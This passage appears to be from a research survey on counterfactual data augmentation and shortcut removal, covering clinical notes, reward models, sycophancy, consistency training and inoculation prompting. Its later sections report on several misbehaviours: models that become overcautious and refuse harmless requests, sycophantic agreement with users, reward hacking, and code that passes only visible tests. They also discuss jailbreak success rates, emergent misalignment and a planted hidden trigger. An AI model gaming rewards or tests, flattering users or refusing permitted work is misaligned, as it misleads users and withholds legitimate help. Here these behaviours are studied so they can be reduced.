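|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| Crowd workers' edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
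| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% |

CORE did better than the crowd workers' edits on the three outside datasets, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, but worse on the experts' edits. Yelp is not a clean out-of-distribution test here, because CORE's search collection contained Yelp reviews. The Amazon row is meant as a baseline for the effect of ordinary data, but it is hard to see why added reviews that make up about 7% of the training set would lower accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points.

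The comparison with ordinary data is more believable for NLI. Dixit and colleagues added about 9,000 examples to MultiNLI, either counterfactuals from CORE or new examples from WaNLI. CORE did better on three of the nine tests from other sources and WaNLI on six, mostly by less than two points. The largest gain from CORE was on HANS, a challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut, where accuracy was 68.2% without added data, 70.9% with WaNLI and 72.6% with CORE. As in the 2020 test with human edits, counterfactuals had no general advantage over new examples for this task.

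SALAD (2025) combines generated text with a contrastive loss. A large language model writes label-flipped versions of sentences as negatives, and the positives are altered sentences that keep the label and the important structure. Using both should make the model less likely to learn to reject any sentence that looks edited, a problem seen with image captions.

### Clinical notes in another caregiver's style

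A language model can also make label-preserving edits to properties that no word list could cover, such as writing style. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied a case where style is a shortcut. Hospitals often send patients with a given condition to particular caregivers. A classifier trained on those caregivers' notes can predict the condition from their writing style, which will not work at another hospital.

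In their causal model, *Y* is the condition and *C* is the caregiver. The condition influences $X^*$, the diagnostic information in the note, and $X^*$ and *C* together produce the written note *X*. The probability of a complete record is

$$P(Y)\,P(C\mid Y)\,P(X^*\mid Y)\,P(X\mid X^*, C).$$

Only $P(C\mid Y)$, which describes who treats which condition, differs between hospitals. A classifier that predicts *Y* from $X^*$ alone is therefore equally accurate at all of them, and no other classifier has a better worst case. Since $X^*$ is not directly observable, Feder and colleagues aim to train on each of the *N* notes as each of the *K* caregivers would have written it:

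$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),\,y_i\big).$$

Here *h* is the classifier and $\hat x_i(c)$ is an estimate of note *i* as caregiver *c* would have written it. The condition $y_i$ is the same in every version, so style no longer helps predict it.

A language model that directly imitates a caregiver's notes can add false facts. Suppose one caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model asked to copy that caregiver's style may invent a high reading for a patient who never had one. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on medications, laboratory results and the label before estimating the effect of style.

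Their clinical method borrows a technique from economics called difference-in-differences. It represents notes as vectors and uses an earlier note from the same hospital stay. For patient *i*, it finds a similar patient *j* who had the same caregiver earlier but whose discharge summary came from caregiver *c*. The estimate is

$$\hat x_i(c) = x_i^{pre} + \big(x_j - x_j^{pre}\big).$$

This assumes that caregiver *c* would have produced the same change from the earlier note to the summary for both patients. The main clinical results use these vectors, not rewritten text. A second version of the method gives a language model the matched texts as style examples and asks it for a rewrite.

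Feder and colleagues trained on intensive-care records from one Boston hospital and tested on notes from other institutions. For extracting medical conditions, their method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. It also did better than reweighting, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO. For detecting personal details left in anonymised notes, it raised the F1 score on outside data from 66.9 to 71.9, while reweighting reached 70.0. Asking a language model for more examples without matching gave 66.5, so additional generated text alone did not improve the score.

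GPT-4 rewrites were tested on restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. On test data without this correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary training, 68% with reweighting, 70% with rewrites matched only on ratings, and 75% with the full method. The full method added 2,537 reviews and the simpler rewrites added 926, so part of the difference between those two could come from the amount of added data.

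### Rewriting or reweighting

Reweighting avoids generation altogether. It gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

so that condition and caregiver are independent in the weighted data. With unlimited data, this also leads to the best shortcut-free classifier. With limited data, the result depends heavily on a few rare examples.

Suppose there are two equally common conditions and two equally busy caregivers, and that 95% of notes follow the usual pairing of condition and caregiver. Notes that break the pairing get a weight of 10 and the others about 0.53. The leading term in the error bound for reweighting is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where *d* is the average squared weight:

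$$d = \sum_{y,c}\frac{(P(y)P(c))^2}{P(y,c)} = \frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

and *p* is the share of notes that follow the pairing. For *p* = 0.95, *d* is 5.3, so 1,000 notes are worth about as much as 190 balanced ones. For *p* = 0.99, *d* is 25. Feder and colleagues print this formula with the two distributions exchanged, which would give only 1.8 at 95% and understates their own case for rewriting.

The corresponding term for perfect rewrites is proportional to $\sqrt{1/N}$, whatever the correlation. Imperfect rewrites add a term equal to the average distance between the generated notes and the ones each caregiver would have written. More training data does not shrink this added term, so with enough data, reweighting should outperform poor rewrites.

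Simulated data showed the same pattern. In one experiment, the edits moved the spurious feature only about 30% of the way to its intended value, but with 1,999 examples they still gave 84.9% accuracy, the highest of the methods compared. For reference, a classifier given only the core features reached 93.4%. When the edits moved the feature only 20% of the way, reweighting did better once the training set was large enough.

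### Editing the test input

All these methods require access to training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged and edit each test input. For every value *s* of a known shortcut, an editor produces a version $\tau(x,s)$ of the text *x*. The final prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions *M* on these versions:

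$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s)).$$

One task is to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Predictions for the female and male versions of the biography are averaged, and the best weight for the female version is the probability, in the training data, that someone with the same job description is a woman. With these weights, the average equals the probability of each occupation given the job description alone.

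In general, that probability cannot be determined from the trained model and unlabelled test texts. Suppose the model gives "paralegal" a probability of 80% for the female version and 20% for the male one. Either of the two training sets below would lead to these predictions.

| Women among paralegals | Women among attorneys | Best weight, female version | Correct probability of "paralegal" |
|---|---|---|---|
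| 80% | 20% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 94% | 50% | 0.8 | 68% |

One can tell from the model how strongly gender shifts its answer, but not what the answer would be without that shift. Unlabelled biographies may not settle this either. For example, they are compatible with both rows if gender is unrelated to occupation in the test data.

Matton and colleagues offer two solutions. The first uses equal weights, which preserve the correct ranking of texts in their model but not the correct probabilities. The second bases the weights on the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. This recovers the best weights if the language model has learned the distribution of its training texts and the edits differ only in the shortcut. An automatic procedure chooses between the two methods by testing whether the shortcut is strong, whether one version nearly always gets most of the weight, and whether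 the weights agree with the model's predictions.

In the second task, the model grades a mathematical solution after reading the user's opinion of it. The researchers fine-tuned six language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on data in which the shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases for one class, then tested them on data with the relation reversed. They trained the models to predict either all the words in each example or only the label. The table gives the average AUC, which is 0.5 for random ranking.

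| Training and task | No edits | Equal weights | Model's weights | Automatic choice | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words, mathematics | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| All words, occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Label only, mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Label only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

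On occupations, the automatic choice came within 0.01 of training on balanced data. On mathematics, it beat balanced training in the first row, but this is a weak comparison because someone with balanced data could train on labels only and reach 0.791. A model can also rank solutions well but misclassify many of them. In the third row, the automatic choice classified only 52.1% of solutions correctly, compared with 71.5% after balanced training, because its probabilities were badly calibrated.

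The occupation result also depends on generated text. The researchers had to change the gender in 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test set, and they used the same editor that the method uses. The mathematics test avoids this problem because a program can replace the opinion sentence exactly.

Without fine-tuning, averaging raised the AUC on mathematics from 0.113 to 0.609. Deleting the opinion gave 0.619, so averaging did not improve the ranking more than deletion did, although its probabilities were better calibrated. Removing a shortcut also lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. On mathematics data with the same correlation as in training, the models trained on all words scored 0.961 without edits and 0.725 with the automatic choice.

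### Wrong labels and unintended changes

Generated edits often have the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found errors in 41% of CORE's film reviews and 40% of its NLI pairs. Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits from each source. Only about half of those from the tighter version of NeuroCounterfactuals had changed the sentiment, and those from the minimal-edit programs did so even less often.

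Such data can still help, because it removes the shortcut and only weakens the core signal. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of originals and edits, and a share $\eta$ of the edits get the new label without any change to the core features. Spurious words that the edits leave alone still appear equally often with each label, so their correlation with the label is zero. By the same calculation as for incomplete human edits, the core features keep a fraction $1-\eta$ of their covariance with the label, or about 0.6 for CORE's error rate.

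This cannot explain CORE's results on film reviews, where the edits amounted to only 7% of the original data. A spurious word that the edits left alone would keep about 0.93/1.07 = 87% of its covariance with the label. The improvement probably came more from the new words that CORE took from other reviews.

An edit meant to preserve the label can damage the core features. Feder and colleagues could not publish real patient notes, so they had GPT-4 write a note about a man with pneumonia and then rewrite it in another doctor's style. The rewrite is shorter and plainer, but it leaves out his history of hypertension, the abnormal findings on his chest X-ray and the instruction to repeat it. If the task were to detect hypertension, the new note would keep a positive label with no direct evidence for it.

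Language models also introduce recurring patterns of their own. Adding NLI edits that GPT-3 wrote without retrieval, many of them simple negations, lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%. Replacing CORE's trained search model with ordinary keyword search lowered it further, to 60.5%. On IMDb, however, CORE's edits contained fewer words strongly tied to one label than the crowd workers' edits did.

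Better filtering would remove some of these errors, but the filter can also rely on a shortcut. A classifier that treats "horror" as negative may discard favourable horror reviews, which the training set lacks. Matton and colleagues used Claude Sonnet to check the gender edits that Claude Opus had written. A program then checked the length, the gendered words and any mention of the profession. These checks should catch obvious failures, but two models from the same developer may miss the same subtle ones. They also kept a paralegal biography in the test set only if the editing model could write male, female and neutral versions of it, so the results exclude the texts that were hardest to edit.

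## Paired data for reward models and assistants, 2023 to 2026

Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgements, which contain spurious correlations. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the assistant learns to exploit it, a problem called reward hacking.

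Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Any property more common among preferred answers can help with this, whether or not it makes an answer better.

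Suppose someone asks whether 51 is prime. One answer is "No, 51 is 3 times 17", and another wrongly says yes in 60 words. If a reward model gives 2 points for being correct and 0.05 points per word, the correct answer scores 2.3 and the wrong one 3.0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the correct answer a 33% chance of being preferred, compared with 88% if length did not count. Flattery can have the same effect. Even if length did not count, a bonus of more than 2 points for praising the user would put a wrong answer that did so ahead of a correct one that didn't.

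### Adding answers to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of preferred answers are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate by counting words. In their own training data, the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of pairs. Their method, whose name stands for "robust reward model", creates new comparisons from existing answers:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers to other prompts.
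2. If only one answer in a pair was written for the prompt, label it the winner.
3. If neither was, label the pair a tie.

The six answers form 15 pairs, of which one is the original, eight have one relevant answer, and six are ties. In those eight, the relevant answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer. If length predicts the winner in 60% of original pairs, it predicts the winner in only (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9 = 51% of all pairs that have one. The same arithmetic applies to formatting, stock phrases and any other property that does not depend on the prompt, including properties nobody has noticed.

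However, every new pair contains at least one irrelevant answer. Among pairs of relevant answers, the longer one still wins 60% of the time. A network could learn to ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant, so the arithmetic alone does not guarantee that the shortcut disappears.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and added new ones. They scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This gave 2.4 million training examples, including the original pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs.

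| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

RRM was trained on more than three times as many examples, so the comparison does not control for the amount of training data. RRM's accuracy on reasoning also fell by four points.

The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant, Gemma-2-9b-it. The assistant wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the assistant more likely to write the best answer and less likely to write the worst. The win rates below are against GPT-4, and the adjusted rates correct for length. ODIN is an earlier method that explicitly separates length from quality.

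| Reward model | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

RRM raised the adjusted win rate by 19 points but the plain win rate by only 2.2. Its main benefit was making the assistant's answers 29% shorter and slightly better, as one would hope after weakening a length shortcut. The candidate answers were all written for the prompt, so the benefit evidently extended beyond off-topic answers. The ties contributed very little. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the assistant scored 8.44 without them and 8.31 with them, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary reward model.

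In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in training. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to choose answers that began with this phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy but also reports that adding answers from other prompts to the training data is effective.

### Better and worse versions of an answer

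Off-topic answers teach a reward model about relevance, but not about what makes one relevant answer better than another. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to provide this information with rewritten answers. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists qualities that matter for the prompt, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and tries to leave the rest alone. The better version is labelled the winner.
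3. Pairs of original or rewritten answers are attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

The rewrites resemble label-flipping edits. For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the two answers about 51 were attached to a question about cooking, the reward model that gives 0.05 points per word would score them 2.7 points apart for length alone, for a loss of 1.42. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would push tied answers apart, so this is presumably a misprint.)

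Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties from two answers meant to differ only in style, but rewriting an answer's style can accidentally change its content. Attaching existing answers to an unrelated question avoids this problem, and of the versions they tested, it did best on RewardBench. The version that did best on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's inputs without changing their meaning, used ties in which the losing answer had been rewritten to match the winner's content.

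The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for two kinds of reward model. A pairwise model takes both answers as input and predicts which one is preferred, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately.

| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
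| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

RRM beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, which supports the earlier result on different training data. The replication is only partly independent, because both teams worked largely at Google DeepMind. Crome beat RRM in all six, mostly because it was more accurate on safety and reasoning. It did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six.

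Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Crome's new answers, so Crome, unlike RRM, could also draw on that model's knowledge of what makes an answer good. When the open-weight Gemma-3-27B wrote the answers instead, Crome's lead over RRM with the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The remaining lead suggests that the method does not depend entirely on Gemini, but a fairer control would give RRM an equal number of pairs labelled by the same language model.

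On reWordBench, the pairwise Gemma-2-9B version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy still showed a relative drop of 19.8% from the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

To see how Crome affects an assistant's answers, Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-*N* selection, in which an assistant writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared the answers picked by Crome and RRM. With 4 candidates, it preferred Crome's choice in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. The rest were ties. Crome won about two thirds of the cases that weren't ties with both 4 and 32 candidates, so the gap grew because there were fewer ties. This is a weaker test than the DPO experiment because the assistant is not trained against the reward and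 has less opportunity to exploit its flaws.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to follow the user's view even when that view is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, studied it in Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters. On questions of opinion, larger size and training to follow instructions increased sycophancy. When the user agreed with a false addition statement, the models also agreed, even though they could otherwise recognise it as false.

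As a remedy, they fine-tuned the models on existing language tasks with a user's opinion added to the prompt. Adding the opinion is a label-preserving edit, and it requires examples with known correct answers.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, removed that requirement. They asked GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice question and saved its reasoning and answer. Then they added a sentence suggesting a randomly chosen option and trained the model to give the saved response to the new prompt. The saved response may be wrong, but training on it teaches the model to respond as if the suggestion were not there.

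The researchers trained on this one cue and tested on eight others, using different question sets. The percentages below show how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, they show how often the model changed its answer. As a control, the researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on its own answers to prompts without cues.

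| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares beside correct answers in examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Request to justify an earlier wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
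| Whether a bet happened to pay off | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training on one cue therefore reduced reliance on most of the others. The effect fell by 16 points on average, and the control accounts for 5 of those points. The exception was the order of the options, perhaps because it adds no text for the model to learn to ignore.

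The training data contained 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. The model kept 63% of its original reliance on untrained cues with these paraphrases, 80% with a single wording, and 88% in the control. About two thirds of the benefit over the control thus depended on varied wording.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method on newer models and proposed a version that trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers. This version minimises the squared distance between the activations for the prompt with a cue and the original activations for the prompt without one, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

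The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Model | Before training | Consistent answers | Consistent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both versions improved the Gemma models by about 10 points or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room for improvement. It gained 3.2 points from training on answers. Its 0.7-point gain from training on activations was within the margin of error. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they were testing their own company's models. The training and test prompts also used the same kind of cue, so the results do not show whether the transfer that Chua and colleagues found occurs in newer models.

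The source of the saved answers affected accuracy on ordinary questions without a suggestion more than the cue did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on these questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on old answers from GPT-3.5, but was 89.1% after training on its own fresh answers.

Irpan and colleagues applied the same idea to jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests that resemble jailbreaks, as well as to ignore the wrapping. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. After training on activations instead,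 the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 52.2% of the time.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves the unwanted behaviour in the training answers and adds an instruction to behave that way. Users later run the model without the instruction. Two teams proposed the method at the same time in 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally adopts both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. Because the two habits always appeared together in the answers, only the instruction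 determined which one the model dropped.

The researchers propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. For a word with predicted probability *p*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that word's score has size $1-p$. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction shrinks the gradient from 0.99 to 0.05.

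To test this, they first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that "You are Bob" means it should answer in Spanish and "You are Alice" means it should use capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly mentioning Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than mentioning capitals. These results partly support the explanation.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a shortcut in text classification. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed the correlation. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions about an irrelevant property, such as shoe size, did much worse.

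In another experiment, a model was trained on programming solutions that passed only the visible test case. With two of the four instructions asking for such solutions, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though all its training examples cheated. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well the method works. In a sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

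How strongly an instruction brings out the behaviour before training helps predict how effective it will be. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. This predictor failed for the untuned Qwen 2 base model, which did not follow the instructions.

Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment across three datasets. The model still wrote insecure code, because the instruction targeted the broader change. An instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention the bad behaviour did not produce this reduction.

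### Side effects and later tests

Inoculation does not remove the behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still bring out the broader misalignment, including one about writing code that did not ask for misaligned behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two also became more likely to follow other harmful instructions. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

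The method also requires developers to know what to inoculate against, just as randomising a spurious feature requires someone to suspect it. But the description can be fairly general. Tan and colleagues used an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" to block a hidden trigger planted in the training data.

Several papers from 2026 report problems with the standard method and propose replacements. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour in its emergent-misalignment experiments, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted behaviour and gives the clean ones varied ordinary prompts. This produced less emergent misalignment than the standard method in all the paper's experiments with harmful advice. But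 someone has to sort the examples first, which is similar to collecting group labels.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares these methods on one task, using models from three open-weight families. Its own method replaces the instruction with a newly learned word. In the table, leakage is how much the unwanted behaviour still appears, on a scale from 0 to 1, and retention is how much of the wanted behaviour the model keeps.

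| Method | Leakage: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Retention: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Standard prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Adapter | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Prompt on selected examples | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
| Newly learned word | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |

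The standard prompt reduced leakage in Qwen and Gemma, but these models also lost most of the wanted behaviour. In OLMo, it halved retention of the wanted behaviour without reducing leakage. These results conflict with the 2025 claim that inoculation largely preserves what developers want the model to learn. Tan and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem when the instruction about Spanish also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals.

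The results for selected examples and adapters come from outside tests of methods that other papers proposed. Selecting examples did well here too, while adapters kept almost none of the wanted behaviour. These results call for some caution because the comparison covers a single task and comes from a paper promoting a competing method. The newly learned word failed on another of the paper's tasks, even though the model had learned it successfully.
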